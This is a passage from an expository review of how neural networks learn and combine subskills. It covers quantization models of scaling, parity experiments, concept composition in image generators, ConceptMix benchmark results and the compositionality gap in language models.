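The table assumes that each quantum helps even when the others are missing. Whether it does depends on how the parts combine. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 32 tasks that each combined two parities using NAND, an operation that gives 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. A network that has learned neither parity can guess 1 and be right three times in four, which corresponds to a loss of 0.81 bits. If it has learned one parity, that parity determines the answer in half of all cases and the network has to guess in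 the other half, for a loss of 0.5 bits. On the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the loss levelled off close to 0.5 bits after the network learned one parity and fell sharply when it learned the other.

With XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, there would have been no pause. Someone who knows only one input can't guess the output better than a coin toss, so the loss would have stayed at 1 bit until the network had learned both. Adding up separate contributions to the loss therefore works for tasks like the earlier one, but on tasks like XOR even a continuous score stays flat until the network has learned every part.

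### The last quantum to arrive

Suppose a composite task scores zero unless the network has learned all k quanta the task requires. Each quantum counts as 1 if the network has learned it and 0 if not, so the product equals the smallest of the k values. If networks always learn quanta in the same order, when a network becomes able to do the task therefore depends only on when it learns the last of the k quanta.

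A task that needs the 12th, 40th and 300th quanta becomes possible when the network learns the 300th. If the task also needs the 200th, it still becomes possible at the same point, whereas in the product model any further imperfect subskill lowers the success rate. If it also needs the 600th, the required network size doubles and, at α = 0.4, the required data grows by a factor of 2.6. The number of subskills matters only because a longer list is more likely to include one that the network learns late.

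For a single task, the smooth product applies again if quanta are learned at random, independent times, because the chance of having all of them is then the product of the separate chances, as in the toy formula from Okawa and colleagues. The product doesn't apply if the timing is random but the order is fixed. Suppose some training runs go faster than others, and at a certain point five quanta are present in 99%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of runs. If the times are independent, 58% of runs have all five. If every run learns the quanta in the same order, any run with the last one also has the other four, so 80% of runs have all five, which is the highest rate that any correlation between subskills allows.

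A benchmark can follow a product curve even if the order never varies, because its tasks need different quanta. Suppose each task needs k quanta, drawn at random in proportion to how often text uses them. The chance that a given draw is a quantum the network hasn't learned is q = n^(−α)/(αζ(α+1)), so the network can do a share (1 − q)^k of the tasks. When k is large, this is close to e^(−kq). If n is proportional to N, it becomes exp(−kcN^(−α)), where c is a constant. The product model gives the same formula for smoothly improving subskills. At α = 0.34, the average score would take nearly four orders of magnitude in network size to rise from 10% to 90%, even though the network would go from failing to passing each task at a specific size. Telling this apart from smooth improvement in subskills would require scores on individual tasks.

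Hu and colleagues followed a single programming problem across model sizes, and the result is ambiguous. The success rate passed through intermediate values, so models didn't go from failing to solving the problem in one step. The rise also paused partway, which would fit quanta that were learned separately and each helped a little, but a pause in one series of models could also be noise.

### Parity problems with a known list of skills

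Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with known quanta to check that the mechanism works in a real network. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own set of three bits among the remaining 100. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

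Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, training steps and data. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data did. They suggest that a network's random starting weights may influence which quanta it learns. If so, the order isn't quite fixed even in these networks, and the chance of having a particular set of quanta would vary more smoothly with size than the last-quantum argument implies.

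Minniti and colleagues tested the same idea with 64 two-bit parities. The weighted average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. These experiments show that separate jumps can produce a smooth curve. They can't show that language works the same way, because the experimenters built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

### Looking for quanta in language models

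Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models on each of about ten million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as it should for a monogenic prediction, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The examples they print are extreme cases of each kind, which they chose after looking through many curves.

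The abrupt cases are weaker evidence than they look. There was only one model of each size, so random variation between training runs could make a curve drop suddenly, as Michaud and colleagues point out. A search through ten million tokens for sharp drops would also find some in any case. The gradual curves are weak evidence too, because many tiny jumps look the same as smooth improvement. Calling a prediction polygenic can explain almost any gradual curve unless someone identifies the quanta independently.

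Michaud and colleagues tried to use gradients to group tokens by the internal machinery a model uses to predict them. A gradient lists how the loss on a token would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If the model uses the same machinery to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, and used an algorithm to sort them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

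The sizes of the clusters give a rough check on the power law. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the quantization model predicts that cluster size falls with rank as a power of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, and found the agreement encouraging. But the uncertainty is so wide that very different loss exponents would also pass the check. The Chinchilla formula's exponent for parameters is 0.34, partly because a floor is subtracted from the loss before fitting, and it would imply a slope of −1.34, which is even closer to the measured one. Another weakness is that the clustering assigns every token to a single quantum, although the loss curves suggest that most tokens depend on several.

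Michaud and colleagues called the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a great many hidden quanta. Most subtasks in the parity data were either solved or unsolved, but the losses on real tokens didn't fall into two groups. The researchers also questioned whether frequency alone sets the order of learning, since some quanta may depend on others.

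### Skills learned one after another

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Michaud co-authored, also examines the order in which networks learn skills. In one experiment, a small network learned two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only when it had finished learning the more common one. Liu and colleagues call this the *domino effect*.

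They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network's weights. Plain gradient descent makes each change proportional to the gradient, so a rare skill gets small changes from the start. Other optimizers adjust for the size of the gradient. In the simplest of these, each weight moves by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its total gradient. The more common skill determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rarer skill then determines them, and the network learns it at full speed. Adam, the optimizer used in the two-task experiment, falls between these extremes.

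If skills are learned strictly one after another, the n-th skill takes n times as long to learn as the first. If they are learned in parallel at speeds proportional to their frequencies, it takes n^(α+1) times as long. At α = 0.4, the tenth skill takes 10 times as long as the first under sequential learning and about 25 times as long under parallel learning. The scaling exponent for training steps is α/(α+1) in the original, parallel model and α in the sequential one. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for parameters as α, the parallel model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for steps or data, and the sequential model predicts 0.34. The Chinchilla fit gave 0.28, and Liu and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the same runs that gave 0.37. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 parity subtasks, the exponents for the best-performing settings tended to fall between the two predictions.

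The domino effect matters for the product model because the two skills were unrelated but were still learned one after the other. Adding separate learning curves, or multiplying the separate chances of having learned each skill by a given time, would miss this. The sequence isn't always strict. In a simplified model that Liu and colleagues fit to these dynamics, skill levels range from 0 to 1, and when one skill is 99% learned, another that appears a tenth as often is already 37% learned. They found a clear domino effect only when skill frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills.

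Skills can also arrive in sequence because one builds on another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute three parities from a string of bits: that of one pair, that of a second pair, and that of all four bits together. The third is the XOR of the first two, and the network began to get it right only after it had mastered both pairs. When the third task used four different bits, the network learned it much later, so it must have been reusing what it had learned about the pairs.

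When the success rates on both pairs reached 100%, their product was also 100%, but performance on the combined task was only starting to improve. The model still had to learn to combine the two parities. By the last-quantum argument, only this skill affects when the model learns the combined task, because it always learns the other skills first.

Minniti and colleagues turn this into a rule for the order of learning. The time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty, given the network's existing skills, divided by the share of examples that require it. For example, calculating x⁸ is hard to learn from scratch but easier for a network that can already square a number. They also cite *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) as evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

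A test with two levels of parity tasks supported the rule. Each upper-level task combined a new parity with the answer to a lower-level task. When upper-level tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as lower-level ones in the training data, the network learned the lower level first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the upper-level tasks first, apparently without relying on the lower-level answers. The subskills a network needs for a task therefore depend partly on the mixture of problems it was trained on, which makes them harder for a researcher to list in advance.

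Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a network whose skills they hadn't designed, a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned to write numbers in English words. They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its gradients during training and built a separate model out of them. Given the correct preceding words, that model chose the same next word as the Transformer 84.7% of the time. The method forces each candidate to be either on or off for a given prediction. It doesn't force candidates to appear suddenly in training, but their learning curves still looked like steps. However, naming numbers follows a short, known procedure, and they haven't tried the method on ordinary text or a large language model.

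### Useful features before any improvement in loss

A neural network may also learn the parts of a task well before its loss improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph. As they increased training compute, the loss on six of the tasks stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped rapidly. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the drop.

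Naidu and colleagues then looked inside the networks for intermediate results of the standard algorithm, such as the carries in an addition. For each one they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to predict the result from the network's internal activity. The probes could predict some carries before the loss dropped, and did better than the same probes on an untrained network. The researchers call intermediate results that can be predicted this early *quiet features*.

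They suggest that the tasks may be all-or-nothing, so that having only some of the required parts doesn't prevent errors. The arithmetic of binary addition supports this explanation, because each digit of the answer is the XOR of two input digits and a carry. A network that has computed the carry but can't yet combine it with both input digits is no more likely to predict the answer correctly than before. The product model predicts this pattern, and here the parts are measured inside the network.

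It also fits poorly with the quantization model, in which networks learn each quantum because it lowers the loss. If learning to carry doesn't lower the loss until other parts are in place, the frequency of carries can't by itself explain why the network learned them early.

To test whether the features matter, Naidu and colleagues erased them from networks that had already learned the tasks. Erasing the carries in 16-bit addition raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction in the network's activity made almost no difference. Another quiet feature, a digit of the first number, was needed for 32-bit addition but not for 16-bit addition and multiplication. These tests show that a finished network uses most of the features, but they don't prove that the early versions led to the later success. Many of the quiet features again became harder to read after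 the loss dropped, which suggests the networks may have switched to a different representation.

The features didn't always appear in the order in which the algorithm uses them, and some that depend on each other seemed to emerge together. A researcher who treated the textbook algorithm's steps as the list of subskills would therefore sometimes have the wrong order, and perhaps the wrong list.

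## Combining concepts in image generators

In experiments on image generators, a researcher can list the subskills in advance by deciding what every picture may contain. Okawa and colleagues studied the multiplication of success rates this way, choosing three properties (shape, colour and size) and watching for the point in training when a network could draw combinations it had never been shown.

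Their network was a conditional diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. Developers train such a network by adding random noise to pictures and having it predict the noise, given a description of each picture. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts, guided by the description at every step. Commercial systems accept descriptions in words, but this network took three binary digits, one per property, so that no failure could come from misinterpreting text.

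### Drawing a small blue triangle

Each picture was 28 pixels square and showed one circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. That makes eight combinations, but the 5,000 training pictures contained only four: the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in a single property. The *concept distance* between two combinations is the number of properties in which they differ. Three of the four unseen combinations, such as the small blue circle, are at distance one from the nearest training combination, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is at distance two.

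After every epoch (one pass through the training pictures), the network drew 50 pictures of each combination, and three classifiers checked their shape, colour and size. The network drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch but made nearly everything red until the tenth. Blue appeared in the combinations at distance one around epoch 20, and in the small blue triangle around epoch 40. When Okawa and colleagues added a fourth property, a black or white background, the network again learned the unseen combinations in order of distance, from one to three.

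They repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour. The order mostly held, but the network learned one combination at distance one before the combinations it had been trained on. They attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs. Some combinations never reached 100%, which they attribute to limited training time, but the classifiers may also be responsible. The classifiers were right about gender 96% of the time, smiling 86% and hair colour 95%. The product of those rates is 78%, so even a perfect generator might not have scored much higher.

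Concept distance doesn't determine whether a network will learn a combination at all. In further runs, Okawa and colleagues swapped the two values of a property, for example by building the training set around a different one of the same eight combinations. The distances stayed the same, but in one such run the network drew triangles when the description specified circles. Okawa and colleagues describe concept distance as only a null model, since it treats every property as equally hard to change.

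### Too few examples, or misleading ones

Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the network to start changing colours. It also needed to see some minimum number of large red triangles before it learned to change shapes. Unseen combinations required more examples than the ones in the training set. They suggest that a developer may be able to keep a harmful concept out of a generator without removing every example, provided few enough remain.

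A network can also fail to combine properties when its training set contains all of them. In one set, the only small object was a blue triangle, and the network drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Okawa and colleagues then trained it further on missing combinations. After they added large blue triangles, the network still couldn't change size independently of shape, and when they added small circles instead, the new pictures overwrote what it had already learned. In the product model, more practice can supply a missing subskill, but here the network had learned size and shape as one thing, and practice on the missing combinations didn't separate them.

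### Was it one late colour?

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance of the small blue triangle by multiplication, but the score in their main text can't establish this because it is defined as a product. It multiplies the probabilities that the three classifiers assign to the right shape, colour and size. The appendix instead defines the score as the share of pictures in which all three classifiers detect the right value. This is a real composite success rate, which one could compare with the product of the three separate rates.

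In this experiment, the comparison would be a weak test of the product model. Suppose that shape and size are each right in 95% of pictures and colour in 30%. All three must then be right in between 20% and 30% of pictures, however the failures are related, and the product of the three rates is 27%. When only one subskill is weak, the composite rate stays close to that subskill's rate whether or not the product model is true.

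The weak subskill was colour. If it rises from 5% to 95% while the other two stay at 95%, the product rises from 5% to 86%. The average of the three rises only from 65% to 95%, so it looks fairly gradual even if colour jumps. The smooth additive score that Okawa and colleagues plotted is therefore not evidence that each property improved smoothly. A network that learned colour abruptly and late would produce both of their curves, so the results fit the last-quantum account at least as well as the multiplicative one.

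The gap between epochs 20 and 40 is a bigger problem for the product model. By epoch 20 the network could draw large blue triangles and small blue circles. If colour were a separate subskill with its own success rate, small triangles should have turned blue at about the same time, but they took another 20 epochs. The network's success with blue depended on what else was in the description, which contradicts the premise that combining subskills adds no difficulty.

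Okawa and colleagues say the model learned blue late because blue was rare in training, where three of the four combinations were red. Three of the four were also circles and three were large, so rarity can't explain why the model learned colour after shape and size unless some combinations were more common than others.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) offer a better explanation in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They found that a network learns a property sooner if changing it alters the picture more, and they call the size of this alteration the *concept signal*. They showed this by training networks on large and small circles in red and blue, leaving out small blue ones, and varying the colour contrast and the difference in size. When size had the stronger signal, a network asked for a small blue circle at first drew something close to a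 small red one, then turned fairly suddenly towards the right combination.

At that turn, the network could already draw small blue circles, but an ordinary request didn't yet produce them. Park and colleagues showed this by testing saved copies of the network from five training runs in three ways:

- With an ordinary request, some runs reached nearly 100% after about 8,000 training steps. Others never succeeded.
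- With an exaggerated request, for a stronger blue than the usual one, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.
- When the researchers added the component for "blue" directly to the network's internal activity, all five again succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

Neither of the last two methods worked before about 6,000 steps, so they can't have supplied the missing ability on their own and must have relied on something the network had only just learned. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished network that encodes the request and put it into earlier copies. In runs where ordinary requests eventually worked, they now worked in the earlier copies from about the same point as the other methods did. After 6,000 steps, the network mainly still had to learn how to translate the request.

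They found a longer delay with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, a network still hadn't produced images of women with hats from ordinary prompts, though changing its internal activity could produce them from about half a million steps onward.

Incomplete descriptions had a similar effect. When the researchers hid the word "red" in half the descriptions of red triangles, three of five runs still failed to draw a blue triangle on request after 2,000 steps, although exaggerated requests worked from about step 1,000. When they hid the word every time, the network drew only red triangles. Park and colleagues compare this to a commercial-scale generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, presumably because captions rarely mention that strawberries are red.

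In the product model, this means an ordinary request tests at least one subskill that wasn't on the list. A researcher who measured only shape, colour and size would conclude that the network learned to combine them at 8,000 steps, or never, when the skill it learned late was reading the request. This also complicates the suggestion about removing harmful examples, because tests with ordinary prompts might miss an ability that a determined user could still bring out. However, Park and colleagues didn't test networks trained on filtered data.

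Success by the two indirect methods also arrived suddenly, so the measurements don't support the idea that subskills improve smoothly either. Park and colleagues propose that learning to control a concept is a phase transition, a change at a definite point in training, and that only the response to ordinary prompts can be delayed arbitrarily.

### How learning one concept affects another

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) derived similar behaviour mathematically in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They replaced pictures with points in space. Each concept has its own axis, the training data form one cluster on each axis, and the network must output the point it receives. The test point combines all the clusters, so it represents a combination of concepts absent from training.

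For a network with a single layer that starts from very small weights, the output for concept i after training time t reaches a fraction

1 − e^(−aᵢt), with aᵢ = σᵢ² + μᵢ²/s,

of its correct value. Here μᵢ is the distance of the cluster from the origin, which plays the part of concept signal, σᵢ is the spread of the examples along that axis, and s is the number of concepts. If the spread is small, doubling the signal makes learning four times as fast.

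This is the same curve as in the toy learning-time formula, and the concepts again don't affect one another. But here the curve shows how far one network has progressed, not the chance that an ability is present. If a classifier counts anything more than halfway from red to blue as blue, the halfway point works like Barak's hurdle, and the network would abruptly start succeeding on the combination when the slowest concept passed that point.

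With two layers, the concepts interfere with each other. A network that has solved the task connects each concept only to itself, but early in training all connections grow, including wrong ones between concepts. A wrong connection from a strong concept to a weak one can push the output for the new combination in the right direction by accident. When the strong concept's own connection becomes large, it suppresses the wrong ones, and the output swings back towards a training cluster. The weak concept's own connection then grows and moves the output towards the new combination.

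Yang and colleagues confirmed this in a diffusion model trained on circles of two sizes and colours. Its error on the small blue circle fell, rose and fell again. If composite success were the product of subskill success rates, a temporary drop in it would mean that at least one subskill had got worse. The theory also explains why some networks never learn a combination. A wrong connection can suppress a concept's own connection before that connection has begun to grow.

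### Prompts with up to eight concepts

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) points out that such studies are small and use simple labels, which leaves a gap between them and systems that generate images from written prompts. It lists the typical failures of those systems as missing objects, properties that leak from one object to another, and concepts they can't separate. Leakage needs at least two objects, so testing one object at a time would never detect it.

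*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024) measured how often image generators succeed as prompts ask for more concepts. Each prompt asked for an object and one to seven further concepts, drawn at random from eight categories that include colours, numbers, textures and spatial relations. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts and graded the pictures by answering one yes-or-no question per concept. Eight image generators each produced 300 pictures at each number of concepts.

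No prompt requested a single concept, so the closest thing to a one-concept score is the share of concepts drawn correctly when a prompt requests two. The table shows that share raised to the power of the number of concepts requested. It also shows the same calculation using the share from prompts that request that number of concepts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was the best of the eight systems.

| System and concepts requested | Share of concepts correct | Product, using the two-concept share | Product, using the share at that length | All concepts correct |
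|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, two | 92% | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| DALL-E 3, four | 83% | 72% | 47% | 50% |
| DALL-E 3, eight | 71% | 51% | 6% | 8% |
| Playground v2.5, two | 84% | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| Playground v2.5, eight | 52% | 25% | 0.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual concepts closely predicts how often an image generator draws all of them correctly, provided the rates come from prompts of the same length. Rates from short prompts give a prediction that is far too high. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on the Skill-Mix writing test. Each concept gets harder to draw in a longer prompt, so a system's success rate with two concepts is not enough to predict its success rate with eight.

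Part of the fall might come from longer prompts having a smaller share of objects, which may be easier to draw than numbers or spatial relations. Before some adjustments, the sampling rule makes objects about 63% of the concepts in the shortest prompts and only 34% in the longest. In two-concept prompts, DALL-E 3 always got colour and style right, but scored 75% on numbers and 61% on spatial relations. The change in the mix can explain only a small part of the fall. Even if DALL-E 3 never failed on an object, the change would lower its share of correct concepts from 92% to about 86%, and at that rate it would still get all eight concepts right 30% of the time (0.86⁸). That estimate leaves out any change in the mix among the other categories.

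Long combinations are also rare in training data. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 captions from LAION, a public collection often used to train image generators. The captions that mentioned an object contained 2.75 of the eight categories on average and never more than six. Of them, 476 specified a colour, but only 24 specified a shape and 20 a spatial relation.

The scores depend on the grader. With a DeepSeek model as grader, DALL-E 3 scored 18% on eight concepts instead of 8%, and human graders also gave much higher scores than GPT-4o for eight concepts. Grading errors multiply too, so a grader that wrongly rejects 3% of correctly drawn concepts will fail 22% of perfect eight-concept pictures.

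### Whether concepts compete

The close match in the table doesn't establish that concepts fail independently. Wi, Kim and Kim (2026) examined this more directly in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* by generating ten images from each ConceptMix prompt and correlating the scores of its concepts. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of concept pairs with a negative correlation rose sharply as prompts got longer. In one of their examples, when the model made an object grey, it often left out the spider or the hammers.

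Ten pictures is a small sample for measuring a correlation. Two unrelated concepts would appear negatively correlated about half the time, and a concept drawn correctly in all ten pictures may have no measurable correlation with anything. As prompts get harder, fewer concepts are drawn correctly every time, which could increase the number of negatively correlated pairs even if concepts don't compete more. Wi and colleagues' training experiment provides better evidence. When they trained the generator with extra weight on concepts that conflicted or were hard to satisfy, negative correlations became less common and more pictures contained everything requested.

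Competition between concepts within a prompt would push the composite rate below the product, while uneven difficulty between prompts would push it above. In DALL-E 3's results, the composite rate is slightly above the product for the longer prompts, so both effects may be small or they may roughly cancel. To tell which, someone would have to compare the composite rate with the product for each prompt, using many pictures per prompt.

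### Newer generators

More recent systems do better on ConceptMix but still score lower as prompts get longer. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen-Image, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. They compared two methods that used the same number of image operations, 16 per prompt for Qwen-Image and 12 for the others. The first method drew that many separate pictures and had a language model that can read images pick the best. The second drew two pictures, had the same model point out mistakes, and corrected them one round at a time. The table gives the percentage of prompts with every concept correct.

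| System and method | Two concepts | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, best of 16 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 60.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen-Image, corrected | 96.5 | 87.4 | 78.9 | 66.5 |
| Nano Banana, best of 12 | 93.8 | 86.6 | 65.8 | 55.4 |
| Nano Banana, corrected | 93.8 | 87.5 | 71.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-Image-1, best of 12 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 71.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-Image-1, corrected | 97.7 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 61.9 |

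These percentages are for the best of many pictures, so the plain product formula doesn't apply to them, and they aren't comparable with DALL-E 3's, which came from single pictures. They fit the earlier calculation that retrying single steps works better than retrying the whole task. Correction added 8 to 17 percentage points with eight concepts and at most 4 with two.

Even with corrections, long prompts succeed less often than short ones. An edit can spoil something that was right, so the method lets the critic return to an earlier picture. The critic can also miss a mistake. Jaiswal and colleagues found that Qwen-Image improved most on spatial relations, size, style and shape, and changed little on objects and colours, which it already drew well.

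Some of the remaining failures may come from the wording of the prompt. In *ConceptMix++* (2025), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote ConceptMix prompts, guided by the scores of earlier versions. The rewritten prompts revealed abilities in DALL-E 3 and two other generators that the original prompts had not, similar to the hidden abilities that Park and colleagues found. But GPT-4o also graded the pictures, so some of the improvement may reflect wording that suited the grader.

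On a different test of complex scenes, *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) gives Google's Nano Banana Pro 89.7 out of 100 for composition and the best open model, FLUX.2-dev, 84.7. Nano Banana Pro scored lowest when a prompt gave an object several properties (85.5) or specified several relations (83.4). Such scores are hard to compare between papers. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists Qwen-Image's score for multiple properties as 79.6 in previously published results and 91.0 in its own evaluation. If those were success rates for single concepts, a model would get eight independent concepts all right 16% of the time at the lower rate and 47% at the higher.

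## Whether language models combine the skills they have

Image generators drew each concept less reliably when a prompt also asked for others, so success rates from short prompts gave predictions that were too high. Experiments on language models have measured the cost of combining more directly. One extra factor in the product represents it:

P = q · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

Here q is the chance that a model combines the parts correctly when it can do each of them. The premise that combining them adds no difficulty means that q = 1. On Skill-Mix, LLaMA-2-13B's q for pairs of literary and rhetorical skills was about 0.20 after training on single skills and 0.65 after training on pairs.

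Dividing the whole-task success rate by the product of the subskill rates gives an estimate of q, but the estimate also reflects anything else that makes the two differ. Correlated failures raise it, sometimes above 1, and subskills that are harder to perform within the whole task lower it. The estimate is most useful when the model almost always succeeds at each subskill, because the whole-task rate is then close to q however correlated the failures are.

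If q, the probability that a model combines its subskills correctly, rises only in larger networks, that rise produces a separate jump in task success. Suppose a task needs three subskills whose losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and the odds of combining them correctly rise a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in network size.

| Size of network | Each subskill | Product of the three | q | Whole task |
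|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 34% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 89% | 71% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

Based on the subskills alone, one would expect the smallest network to do the task a third of the time. The composite loss is the sum of −ln q and the losses on the parts, and while q is small, −ln q makes up nearly all of it. So q determines when and how steeply the curve for the whole task rises, but why q rises late still needs to be explained.

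### Two known facts and a missing answer

A model must know who employs Ana and where that employer is to say which city Ana's employer is based in. In 2022 Press and colleagues introduced the term *compositionality gap* for the share of such two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both steps correctly when asked them separately. Both subskill rates are 1 on questions selected this way, so the gap equals 1 − q.

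*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* cites their work for the finding that models combine skills more easily when they write out intermediate steps. It also lists *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues (2023), among the studies in which models managed simple subtasks but often failed at tasks that combined several. Reasoning models now routinely write out such steps, which turns a two-step question into two single-step ones. The gap remains a problem when a model has to answer without writing out the steps.

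To find out why, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only a chosen group of facts, so the model was never trained to combine the rest. The model had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

The network soon fitted its training questions. It began to answer new combinations of the practised facts only after much more training, and it eventually got them all right. Later still, it improved on questions whose first fact had appeared in training only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. The network had learned both facts in every case, so q rose late for some questions and stayed at about zero for others.

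Zhang and colleagues traced the delay to how the network represented the linking entity, which is Ana's employer in the example. The network had identified the employer by the fifth layer, but early in training its internal representation of the employer differed depending on which fact had led there. The researchers took the representation produced by one fact and inserted it into a question that reached the same entity through another. The share of questions the network still answered correctly after this swap rose during training, together with accuracy on new combinations.

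The permanent failures had a different cause. When the network answers a single-step question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers just pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, and they haven't learned to do this for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up those single facts from internal representations instead of words, accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially without any new two-step examples. A network that passed its output through the same layers a second time succeeded on every kind of question. So q can depend on the network's design, even if the network recalls every fact perfectly.

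### Drilling the parts

To solve an arithmetic word problem, a model has to decide which calculations to do and then do them. Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laying the Foundation First?*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models extra training in arithmetic, in applying arithmetic within word problems, or in both. They tested the models on a set of school mathematics problems rewritten to use longer numbers.

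| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| With arithmetic drills | 13.8% | 22.5% |
| With practice in applying arithmetic | 24.7% | 32.7% |
| With both | 28.1% | 36.6% |

If drills raise one of the p's and applied practice raises q, drills should multiply the score by the same factor whether or not the model has had applied practice. Drills multiplied Mistral's score by about the same factor in both cases, 1.10 without applied practice and 1.12 with it. For LLaMA-2 the factors were 1.01 and 1.14, so drills helped noticeably only with applied practice. However, the two kinds of training overlapped, because the applied examples spelled out each calculation in the same style as the drills and so probably improved arithmetic as well.

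Showing a model more examples of the separate skills can even make it worse at combining them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks, giving examples in the prompt instead of training on them. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words", so "Rich Humble" with both signs should become "Proud Poor". Adding examples with both signs helped, but adding examples with only one sign usually lowered accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy dropped by 7.5% on average as the number of examples per simple task went from 2 to 30.

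The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. Showing intermediate steps in the composite examples didn't reliably help, because a model could match a simple example to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a composite one with a step marked as missing. The models could already handle opposites and word order, so the main difficulty was identifying that the question required both.

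### The order in which skills appear in pretraining

These experiments train or prompt a model for a particular combination of skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied combinations that arise during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They tested copies of open models saved at different points in training, up to a trillion tokens in. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper's text gives the number of models as nine, but its main table of correlations has ten.

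The study included 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. Another 38 tasks chained such operations. One was to turn a verb into its gerund and put it in capitals, so that "run" became "RUNNING". A task counted as having emerged at the first saved copy of the model whose accuracy on it passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% for the main comparison.

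Different models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The correlation was only about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score. The similarity is therefore in when tasks reach a useful level, not in when a particular model makes most of its progress.

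Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22 (29%), the composite emerged before one part 19 times and before both parts 3 times. Those 3 cases all involved giving a first letter. A composite can emerge before one of its parts only if it doesn't require that part or if the part's separate test is harder than what the composite involves. For example, a model can give the first letter of "AFGHANISTAN" in lower case without converting the whole word.

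The product model predicts that a composite task will pass the threshold after its parts even when q = 1, so the fact that composites usually come later is not evidence that combining skills causes additional failures. If two independent parts have each just reached 80%, their product is 64%, and it reaches 80% only when each part reaches about 89%. Estimating q would require comparing the accuracies at each saved copy, but the study analyses the order in which tasks pass the threshold.

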